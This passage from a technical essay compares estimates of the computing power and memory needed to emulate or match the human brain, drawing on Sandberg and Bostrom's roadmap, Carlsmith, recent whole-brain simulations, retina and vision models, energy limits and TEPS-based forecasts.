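This assumes 10,000 compartments for each of 10¹¹ neurons and a time step of a tenth of a millisecond. However, the roadmap lists the 10³ operations as the number needed for a whole millisecond, or ten steps, which would make the total 10²¹ FLOP/s. This lower figure fits the Hodgkin-Huxley model better, since the model takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond. An appendix to the roadmap multiplies the same 10¹⁵ compartments by 1,200 operations per *second* to get 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Correcting the unit to milliseconds gives about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

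The roadmap's spiking-network figure, by contrast, is too low. It assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations per update and 1,000 steps per second, which makes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s instead of the stated 10¹⁸. With both corrections, an electrophysiological model needs 100 times as much computing power as a spiking network, rather than the 10,000 times implied by the published figures.

For metabolites, Sandberg and Bostrom assume ten times as many compartments, 100 substances in each, and 1,000 operations per substance at every time step. That seems like more than necessary for chemicals whose concentrations change over seconds. A program that updated the slow ones less often could need far fewer than 10²⁵ operations per second.

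All these calculations update every object at every step, whether or not anything has happened to it. At Carlsmith's firing rates, a spike arrives during at most one in a thousand synapse updates. In the rest, the program only calculates how far the effect of the last spike has faded.

A program can often skip those visits. If the effect of a spike fades exponentially with time constant τ, the effect remaining after any interval t is the old one multiplied by e^(−t/τ), so the program can wait until the next spike and multiply once. It can also keep a single running total of all the inputs to a neuron that fade at the same rate. Most of the gap between the roadmap's spiking network and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes from this programming choice, since the two estimates rest on fairly similar assumptions about the biology.

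Zanichelli and colleagues point out that this shortcut is hard to apply to Hodgkin-Huxley neurons because their voltages and channels change continuously. In a large, densely connected network with high firing rates, managing the events can also take up much of the computing power the shortcut saves.

The same appendix of the roadmap also contains an arithmetical error in its storage figures. It gives 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits for 10¹⁵ compartments of 14 bytes each, but the product is 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14,000 terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the larger number as the top of the roadmap's range, so this error accounts for part of the huge spread in storage estimates.

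An emulated brain would also need a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing virtual environment takes several hundred trillion FLOP/s, which they left out because it is tiny compared with 10¹⁸. It would add substantially to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, though an AI that works through text could do without the environment.

### What $1 million buys

Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when $1 million would buy enough processing power for each level. They used two price trends, one for ordinary computers and a faster one for supercomputers:

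| Level | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology, 10²² FLOP/s | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome, 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 2087 | 2044 |

The supercomputer dates start from the wrong price. Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million, but the forecast treats that much computing as available for $1 million in the same year. If performance grows tenfold every 3.7 years, 10¹⁵ does become 10¹⁸ in 2019, but only for a buyer with Roadrunner's budget. Elsewhere in the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula that uses the correct price:

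millions of FLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((year − 2008) / 3.7)

It puts 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for $1 million in the middle of 2026.

Machines of that power exist. *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer* (Maruccia, 2026) lists five that reached at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in a standard test with 64-bit numbers. LineShine in Shenzhen came first with about 2.2 × 10¹⁸, ahead of El Capitan in California with 1.8 × 10¹⁸. But Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of such a machine at $600 million. At that price, El Capitan provides only 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per million dollars.

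Cards made for AI do better because they can use shorter numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre cards at over 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 10¹⁵ per card. At an assumed $30,000 each, $1 million buys 33 cards, not including the equipment to house and connect them.

| Basis | FLOP/s for $1 million in 2026 |
|---|---|
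| Roadmap's trend for ordinary computers | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Roadmap's trend for supercomputers, at the correct price | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| El Capitan at $600 million, 64-bit | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| H100 cards at $30,000, 16-bit | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

The 2019 forecast was too optimistic, even after it was corrected. In 64-bit arithmetic, hardware has stayed close to the cautious trend that led to 2042. In 16-bit arithmetic, which may be precise enough for simulated neurons, hardware is about ten times ahead of that trend but would still need to be about 30 times faster to reach 10¹⁸. Cards newer than the H100 narrow this gap.

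The forecast for memory was less accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that by 2019, $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for a spiking network. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the June 2026 list, has about 13,000 terabytes, less than twice that amount. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 22,680 nodes (separate computers joined by a network) with 576 gigabytes each. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom considered processing power a more serious obstacle than storage, but Zanichelli and colleagues consider storage more serious.

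### The 2025 estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues repeated the exercise with a method that Skocik and Long had used in 2014. They count the operations in the equations for a neuron and for a synapse, then scale the result up to all the neurons and synapses in a brain. They do this for two models:

- The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Such a neuron adds up its inputs while the total slowly leaks away, and it fires when the total crosses a threshold. Each spike affects the receiving cell along a fixed curve that rises and then falls.
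- The more complex model divides each neuron into five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments. Its synapses become stronger or weaker for a short time after use.

The estimates for a mouse brain are about 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. For a human brain, they are about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes. The human processing estimate equals the roadmap's corrected spiking-network estimate and is 100 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

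A simple calculation reproduces the size of this estimate. Simulations of this kind typically update everything every tenth of a millisecond. If 10¹⁴ synapses each need about ten operations per update, they take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Even with five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron, each needing 1,200 operations per millisecond, 86 billion neurons take only about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 5% of what the synapses need. With 100 compartments per neuron, the neurons would need about as much computing power as the synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly detailed models could require hundreds.

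If the program updates synapses only when spikes arrive, complex neurons replace synapses as the main use of computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this approach to reduce the total computing power needed by a couple of orders of magnitude.

They present all these numbers as theoretical loads, so the simulations that researchers have actually run are a useful check.

### Simulations the size of a human brain

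Several teams have run networks with about as many neurons as a human brain or one of its main parts. Yamazaki and colleagues ran an early one, a simulated human cerebellum, on Japan's K computer, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Lu, Du and colleagues simulated all the major brain regions on a cluster of GPUs (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022). Feng and colleagues ran their whole-brain model, CerebroSim, on LineShine, which has no GPUs. Researchers at Jülich in Germany have shown that a spiking network as large as the human cerebral cortex can run on the supercomputer Jupiter, according to DCNews' *Cercetătorii vor simula creierul uman pe supercomputerul Jupiter din Europa*.

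| Simulation | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Time per second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum, K computer | 82,944 nodes | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 seconds |
| Whole brain, Lu and colleagues | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 seconds |
| Whole brain, CerebroSim | 18,432 nodes, no GPUs | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not reported |
| Cortex, Jupiter | GPUs, number not reported | 20 billion | 100 trillion | not reported |

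The cerebellum model and both whole-brain models use versions of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, so they belong to level 4 of the roadmap. In *China unveils top 10 applications of homegrown AI supercluster* (2026), the Emirati news agency WAM reports a still larger model, a "digital twin" of the human brain with 100 billion neurons. The article doesn't give the type of neuron or the simulation's speed.

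Lu and colleagues give the most useful account of speed. Their model took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity when the neurons fired about 7 times per second, 79 seconds at 15 spikes per second, and 119 seconds at 30. Quadrupling the firing rate therefore less than doubled the running time. All three rates are well above the 0.1 to 1 spike per second that Carlsmith considers realistic. Extending the trend downwards suggests that the model would still be about 50 times slower than real time at one spike per second. Most of the running time seems to be spent on work that continues whether or not the neurons fire.

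Running the simulation in real time would take about 900,000 cards if speed rose in proportion to the number of cards. In practice, speed would rise less than that, because more cards also have to exchange more messages. Lu and colleagues used cards with only 16 gigabytes of memory, which limited how many neurons each card could hold.

Lu and colleagues also had to simplify the wiring to make the model fit. Neurons in the model's cortex average 1,000 inputs and those in its cerebellum 100, though they note that a real human neuron may have as many as 10,000. These averages imply about 24 trillion connections, half the total they report, perhaps because each connection acts through two types of receptor. The model has no delays between neurons, and its synapses don't learn. It runs in steps of one millisecond, which changed the neurons' voltages by about 5% over one second compared with steps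 a thousand times shorter, and the error tends to grow in longer runs.

CerebroSim has twice as many synapses and includes realistic delays. The main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds of computation, but Feng and colleagues don't report how long a period of brain activity it simulated, so its slowdown is unknown. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on nodes with a combined peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸, a utilisation of about 1%. LineShine reaches 80% utilisation in the standard supercomputer test. Unlike that test, delivering spikes requires many scattered reads from memory and very little arithmetic.

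CerebroSim also provides an independent check on the 2025 memory estimate. It needs at least 4,608 nodes to hold the whole brain. These nodes have about 2,700 terabytes of memory in total, near the top of the 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues calculated.

Adding biological detail quickly reduces the size of the brain that a machine can simulate. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. It used 145,728 nodes, or one for every 62 neurons. In CerebroSim, each node simulates 4.7 million neurons. The nodes differ in power, so the comparison is inexact, but much of the gap comes from the difference in detail between the neuron models.

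Smaller networks can also run slowly on less hardware. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review, describes a model of one human hemisphere with millions of neurons. Simulating ten seconds of activity takes about 200 core-hours on a machine with 768 cores. If the program keeps all the cores busy, that is about 16 minutes, or 94 times slower than real time. Such speeds make it hard to run a model repeatedly while adjusting its settings. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports simulating a much smaller circuit, a patch of cortex, 22.7 times faster than real time.

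### Brain-sized networks that cannot think

None of these simulations reproduces human thought. Thomas Nowotny, a University of Sussex researcher quoted by DCNews, says scientists can't yet simulate a brain, although they can now run simulations as large as one.

The simulations' main shortcoming is their wiring. Lu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how strongly one small region connects to another, then generated the individual connections at random within those limits. Zanichelli and colleagues require even a minimal emulation to follow an accurate map of the synapses. The largest human sample mapped in that detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain.

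Lu and colleagues compared their model with scans of the person whose brain it represents. At rest, the simulated and measured signals had a correlation of 0.93, but they had adjusted the model to fit those signals. They made the adjustments using a version with only 200 million neurons, one for every 430 in the brain, and 100 connections per neuron. Much larger networks built in the same way produced very similar signals, so a close match to the scans reveals little about whether the additional neurons do anything useful.

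Lu and colleagues also gave the simulated brain a visual task. One of them looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each was. They inferred the input to the simulation's visual area from his brain scans rather than from the pictures themselves, let the activity spread through the network, and used a separate statistical model to turn the result into a rating. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with his.

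The cerebellum simulation came closer to performing a brain function by itself. It reproduced the activity behind a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, with firing rates in the range measured in animals. This reflex is a real function of brain tissue, but it is much simpler than reasoning.

CerebroSim's synapses are also fixed. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought biologists knew too little about it to set realistic values across the whole brain. They compared the firing patterns of a healthy and an epileptic version of the model. They acknowledge that the output of spiking simulations doesn't yet match signals from brain scans.

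Fixed, random synapses also let CerebroSim save memory much as Izhikevich did, by regenerating connections from a formula instead of storing them. In a test on 0.78% of the brain, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. The method would not work for an AI that had learned anything, because its learning would be stored in the strengths of individual synapses, which a random formula could not regenerate.

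## Estimates from vision, physics and communication

Estimates based on counting synaptic events depend on how many operations each event is assumed to take, and the assumptions range from one to thousands. Carlsmith's other three methods (functional, limit and communication) don't need this assumption. He trusts them less than his mechanistic method, but they could still be used to check whether its range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is badly wrong.

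### Scaling up from the retina

For the functional method, a researcher picks a part of the brain whose work engineers can already reproduce, and scales up the computing power they needed:

FLOP/s for the whole brain = FLOP/s for the task ÷ share of the brain that does it

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million cells, called ganglion cells, send the retina's output along the optic nerve. Moravec assumed that each one reports on a small patch of the scene by detecting either an edge or a movement. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections per second, because people can't tell separate images apart at much higher rates:

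10⁶ cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

By Moravec's figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this to 100,000, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

The result depends heavily on the scaling factor. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Scaling by weight is also uncertain, since Sarpeshkar's figure for the retina's weight is 20 times Moravec's. Depending on the factor used, Moravec's 10⁹ for the retina becomes 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, preferred to scale by the number of neurons. Moravec objected that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so each may not be equivalent to a neuron elsewhere.

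Moravec's estimate of 10⁹ also omits several things the retina does besides detecting edges and movement. The retina anticipates where a moving object is going, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day.

Newer models of the retina, which are neural networks trained to predict how an animal's ganglion cells spike in response to natural scenes, need far more computing power. Carlsmith estimates that a 2019 network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, and a 2017 network by Batty and colleagues about 10⁸. For a million cells, that makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

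He treats these higher figures as only weak evidence, because the networks may be much larger than they need to be. The 2019 network would use about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the output of 2,500 cells from a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, can identify the main object in ten larger colour images every second with about half as much computation. Recognising an object involves much more than detecting edges, so it would be surprising if the retina's simpler job took more computation. Predicting exact spikes is also more demanding than extracting the information an animal needs.

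Even the high figures may be too low, because the retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain and its signals flow mostly in one direction, whereas the cortex has many feedback loops. Still, several retina specialists Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to estimating the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina.

### Recognising images

Carlsmith also used EfficientNet-B2 to estimate the computing power of the visual cortex. The network needs about 10⁹ operations to sort an image into one of 1,000 categories. The correct category is among its top five guesses 95% of the time, which is roughly as accurate as a person. People can recognise about ten images per second, so running the network at that speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

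The internal features of image-recognition networks partly predict activity in the visual cortex. In monkeys, one network's features predicted 52% of the explainable variation in the spikes of the first visual area, V1, and another network's predicted about half of the explainable variation in a later area. The networks learned these features by training to label pictures, not to match brain recordings.

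However, the visual cortex does much more than label pictures. In mice, V1 activity also reflects the animal's own movements and where it thinks it is in a virtual maze. In recordings from 307 V1 neurons in monkeys, the image shown explained more than 15% of the variation in spiking for only about half of the cells. Image-recognition networks also fall short of human vision. When researchers tested networks on a new set of everyday photographs, performance fell by 40% to 45%. People can also distinguish far more than 1,000 kinds of object.

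To estimate the brain's computation from the network's, Carlsmith therefore had to guess what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes to labelling images, and how much more computation a network would need to label them as well as a person in every respect. He assumed that the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and that V1 has 0.3% to 3%.

| Estimate | Share used for labelling | Extra computation needed | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
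|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of V1 | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

He admits that he made up both inputs. He worries more that the question may not have an answer, and compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. If there is no true fraction, an estimate of one millionth can't be called cautiously low.

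The estimates in the table go well beyond 10¹⁷ FLOP/s only if EfficientNet-B2 uses less than a thousandth of the computation needed to replace just 1% of V1. Carlsmith takes this as a weak sign that his mechanistic range isn't far too low. But labelling an image is one of the less compute-intensive tasks in computer vision. EfficientDet-D7, a network that finds and locates several objects in one image, needs about 300 times as many operations per image. If he had started from that network, every estimate in the table would have been a few hundred times higher.

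### Speech, translation and hearing

Other researchers have applied the functional method to language and hearing. Carlsmith collected three of these estimates but did not check them:

| Task | Computing power for the task | Assumed share of the brain | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech (Drexler, 2019) | 10⁹ FLOP/s | more than 0.1% | less than 10¹² FLOP/s |
| Translating one sentence per second (Drexler, 2019) | 10¹¹ FLOP/s | 1% | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
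| Locating sounds (Kurzweil, 2005) | 10¹¹ calculations per second | 0.1% | 10¹⁴ calculations per second |

Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, concluded from several such comparisons that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the "basic functional capacity" of the human brain. He estimated the share of the brain's activity, rather than its tissue, that could be contributing to each task at a given moment, because one region may do several jobs at once.

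Such comparisons are difficult because a person does more than the machine while performing the same task. Someone who listens to a sentence also works out what the speaker wants, notices their mood and remembers what they said. If only a tenth of the activity that Drexler attributed to translation were needed for translating, the estimate for the whole brain would rise from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is still a tenth of his limit of 10¹⁵, so his conclusion would hold despite fairly large errors of this kind.

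Kurzweil's best-known figures are higher than his estimate from hearing. According to Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Kurzweil considered 10¹⁶ calculations per second sufficient for a machine that does the same job as every region of the brain. For a full simulation of its neurons and synapses he gave 10¹⁹:

10¹⁶ synaptic events per second × 10³ calculations per event = 10¹⁹ calculations per second

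Kurzweil's higher estimate, 10¹⁹ calculations per second, multiplies 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second by 1,000 calculations per event. Both factors are ten times Carlsmith's highest values, the first because Kurzweil assumed much higher firing rates. His lower estimate is 10¹⁶ calculations per second, because he thought imitating what a brain region does takes far less computation than imitating all its parts.

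### Current language models

Drexler's examples were systems that each did one job. A large language model can translate, write programs and answer questions with the same network, so it covers a much broader range of human work. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies and adds once for every active parameter. The parameters are the numbers the model learned in training, and many recent models use only some of them for any one token. The computing power for a single stream of text is therefore about:

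FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

One model released in 2026 has 49 billion active parameters. At 50 tokens per second, it needs about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. This estimate leaves out the computation that relates each new token to the earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer.

This is half the low end of Carlsmith's range and 1/200 of his central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The model generates text at more than ten times the speed of ordinary speech. At a speaking pace, it would need less than 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

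For any task that such a model performs as well and as quickly as a person, this calculation shows how much computing power is enough. It is better evidence than a guess about neurons because the program exists, and it makes it hard to argue that fluent language alone requires anything like 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. However, the figure applies to one stream. If the model needs a hundred parallel attempts to solve a problem, it needs a hundred times the computing power. Writing a long chain of reasoning before answering delays the answer but doesn't increase the FLOP/s required.

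The comparison is a poor guide to a brain-like AI, which would work on different principles. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it runs, so the 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s excludes the computation a brain-like AI would need to learn as it worked. The two might also split computation differently between training and running, since developers can train a small model for longer to reduce the computation needed to run it.

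Scaling the language model up to a whole brain requires knowing what share of the brain's work the model does, and nobody knows how to measure this. The total would be 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s if the model did 10% of what the brain does, and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if it did 0.1%. Better training would also lower the estimate if it improved the model without increasing its size or the computing power needed to run it.

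### The energy needed to erase information

Physical laws limit how much any object can compute, but some of the limits are too high to be useful. In 2000 Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The brain's small power supply implies a much lower limit.

The calculation uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing information. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy has fallen. (Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in.) The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell lost. The computer pays for this by releasing heat:

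minimum energy per erased bit = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. The brain gives off its heat to blood and skull at about 310 kelvin, so each erased bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second

The true limit is somewhat lower, because perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to maintenance rather than signalling.

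Carlsmith then converts this limit to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, allowing one operation per erased bit. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases more. A chip that combines two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result and discards the originals erases at least eight bits, which lowers the limit to 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Multiplication also erases bits at intermediate steps. An efficient present-day circuit erases 512 bits in an 8-bit multiplication, so a perfectly efficient machine using that design could do only about 10¹⁹ multiplications per second on the brain's power.

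### Objections to the energy limit

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but not for computation in general. A computer that keeps enough information to run each step backwards doesn't have to erase anything. After adding two numbers, for instance, it can store one of them alongside the sum and later recover the other. In theory, any computation can work this way with a manageable amount of extra time and memory. If the brain did this, it could compute far more than its energy supply seems to allow.

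It might also take many operations to reproduce whatever the brain does when it erases a single bit. The limit certainly doesn't apply to a program that tracks the brain's physical details, such as the roadmap's chemical simulations at 10²⁵ FLOP/s and above, because such a program calculates a great deal that the brain doesn't need to compute.

Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought the limit would hold anyway. Jess Riedel pointed out that perception mostly discards information. For example, trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to decide whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right. Jared Kaplan expected computing systems in general to erase about one bit per operation.

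Other arguments concern the brain's hardware. A computer that avoids erasure saves energy only if its parts waste almost none, and the brain's parts waste a lot. One spike in the cortex releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times k_B × T of energy, mostly to pass on a single yes-or-no signal. Neurons are large, warm and noisy, and they rely on chemicals drifting across gaps, which always increases entropy. Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasure, was less certain, and thought some processes in the brain might waste almost no energy and might play a part in computation.

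Christiano argued for a tighter upper limit based on ATP, the molecule that supplies most of a cell's energy. He was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second, so it would do the equivalent of less than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith considers it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. But he recognises that the arguments he finds most convincing are judgements about how efficient neurons are, and don't really depend on Landauer's principle. Someone who thinks neurons contain an undiscovered, far more efficient process could reject those judgements without contradicting any law of physics.

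### Traversed edges per second

AI Impacts approached the problem through communication because moving data often takes more effort than calculating in large computers. The same may be true of the brain, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that at least 10% of the brain's energy is used for communication. Spikes carry nearly all of the brain's long-distance messages, which makes communication easier to measure than computation.

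TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. In the standard test, a computer generates a huge random network of points joined by links (the "edges"). It picks a starting point and works outwards until it has followed every link it can reach. The score is the number of links it follows per second, and it depends mainly on how quickly the machine can fetch scattered data. AI Impacts treated neurons as the points, synapses as the links, and each spike arriving at a synapse as one link followed:

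1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

This is a count of synaptic events under another name, so it isn't independent evidence about how active the brain is. It does add a different way to compare that activity with a computer.

The comparison assumes that the brain is similar enough to the networks used in the test. The largest test networks at the time had about 2 × 10¹² points with an average of 32 links each, while the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with several thousand links each. AI Impacts expected this to make little difference, because the time needed depends mostly on the number of links. The test networks' random links should also be harder to follow than the brain's, many of which are local. A spike might carry more information than one step through a network, since its timing can matter, but one of the researchers expected this to change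 the result by less than a factor of two.

### From TEPS to FLOP/s

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts the brain's estimated TEPS to FLOP/s using eight supercomputers that had been rated on both measures. The supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS, and the same ratio gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain.

The conversion works only if the brain balances computation and communication in the same proportion as those eight machines, and AI Impacts says it had not investigated whether this is likely. One test is whether the ratio holds even for other computers. Graph500, which ranks machines by TEPS, lists the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at 2.04 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, and Rathi gives its processing speed as 4.88 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In late 2025, NVIDIA reported a record of 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS on 8,192 H100 cards, whose combined 16-bit peak is about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

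| Source of the ratio | FLOP/s per TEPS | Resulting estimate for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Eight supercomputers used by AI Impacts | 500 to 600 | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Fugaku | 2,400 | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| 8,192 H100 cards, 16-bit | 20,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |

Part of the increase comes from rating the H100 on lower-precision arithmetic. The brain is the same in all three rows, so the differences come entirely from how engineers design computers. AI chips have much more arithmetic capacity relative to communication than older supercomputers had, and nothing suggests that the brain evolved the same balance.

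Christiano compared the brain with the V100, an older Nvidia data-centre card that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Assuming ten bits per spike, he estimated that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. The V100 reads 10¹² bytes per second from its memory and exchanges 3 × 10¹¹ with other chips, so it communicates 10 to 300 times faster. If evolution, compared with human engineers, was about as good at building computation as communication, the brain should perform no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

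Comparing memory leads to the opposite conclusion. Carlsmith calculates that storing one byte for each synapse would require the on-chip memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform at least 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The estimate changes more than a thousandfold depending on which feature of the V100 one compares with the brain. Carlsmith had not checked Christiano's figures and gives them little weight.

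### The $100-an-hour forecast

In 2015 AI Impacts also forecast when a machine would match the brain's communication at a cost comparable to a well-paid worker's wage. A billion TEPS then cost about $0.26 an hour, so matching the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years. At that rate, the cost would fall below $100 an hour in about 2022 if the brain is at the bottom of the range, and in 2028 or 2029 if it is at the top.

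In the record NVIDIA reported, each H100 contributed about 5 × 10¹⁰ TEPS, so matching the brain's estimated range would take roughly 360 to 12,800 cards. A $30,000 card used continuously for three years costs about $1.14 an hour. The total is $410 to $15,000 an hour, excluding electricity, networking and a building.

On these figures, the cost fell about 11-fold in ten years, whereas the forecast implied a roughly 300-fold fall. Even the easiest version of the forecast, $100 an hour by 2022 for the bottom of the range, had not come true by late 2025. The price would still have to fall by a factor of four, which newer cards might achieve before 2029. At the top of the range, the price would have to fall another 150-fold in about three years. This check is approximate because it relies on an assumed purchase price and on one very large machine, and a smaller cluster might get more performance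 from each card.

However, the fastest machines already have raw speeds within the brain's estimated range. When AI Impacts made its estimate, the fastest machine reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, just above the range's lower limit. The H100 cluster is 18 times faster, at almost two thirds of the range's upper limit.

### The survey of published estimates

AI Impacts (2015) also gathered other people's estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities, which range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Much of the list comes from an appendix to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. AI Impacts warned that it had not reviewed these estimates and that some "do not appear superficially credible". It last updated its page in 2019, before Carlsmith's report, and had not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

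The range therefore shows what people have published, and there is no special reason to think its midpoint of 10²⁰ is right. The survey also mixes estimates for copying the brain's physical details with estimates for doing the same work by any means. The highest figure, 10²⁸ FLOP/s, is more than a million times the limit that Carlsmith derives from the brain's energy supply. It could make sense for a very detailed simulation of brain tissue, but as an estimate of what thinking requires, it would mean that the brain does the equivalent of more than a million FLOP for each bit it erases.

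## Running the brain's algorithm without simulating its neurons

Engineers who understood how the brain thinks could program its methods directly on a computer chip, without simulating neurons. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that such a program would need far less computing power than Carlsmith's count of synaptic events suggests. He picks low values for the quantities in that count, then divides the result by about 100.

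### From Carlsmith's count to a ceiling of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

Carlsmith's range for synaptic transmission was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Byrnes's choices shrink it as follows:

| Step | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁴ synapses instead of up to 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ |
| 0.1 spikes per second instead of up to 1 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |
| 1 FLOP per synaptic event instead of up to 100 | 10¹³ |
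| Algorithm written directly for the chip (÷ 100) | 10¹¹ |

Byrnes keeps 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as "a very conservative upper bound" instead of relying on the last line. This bound is a thousand times higher than the result of his own steps.

His reasons for the first two choices are fairly strong. He traces the figure of 10¹⁵ synapses to two sources. One is an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and the other is a calculation that rounded up several numbers and treated every neuron like a pyramidal cell of the cortex, which has thousands of synapses. The count for the neocortex alone is 1.64 × 10¹⁴, so 10¹⁴ for the whole brain is probably a little low. For the firing rate, he averages over synapses instead of neurons, so interneurons, which are small and fire fast, have little effect on the average. He still allows for 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, which would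 put the last line of the table at 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s.

Assuming one operation per event is riskier. Byrnes cites a paper in which the synapses and dendritic spikes of pyramidal cells do little more than simple yes-or-no logic, which might take much less than one FLOP per event. He calls the paper only suggestive and strongly suspects that they do other things too. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep network to imitate one pyramidal cell, and it needed about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond. A theory of what dendrites are for can't show which figure is closer to what thinking requires.

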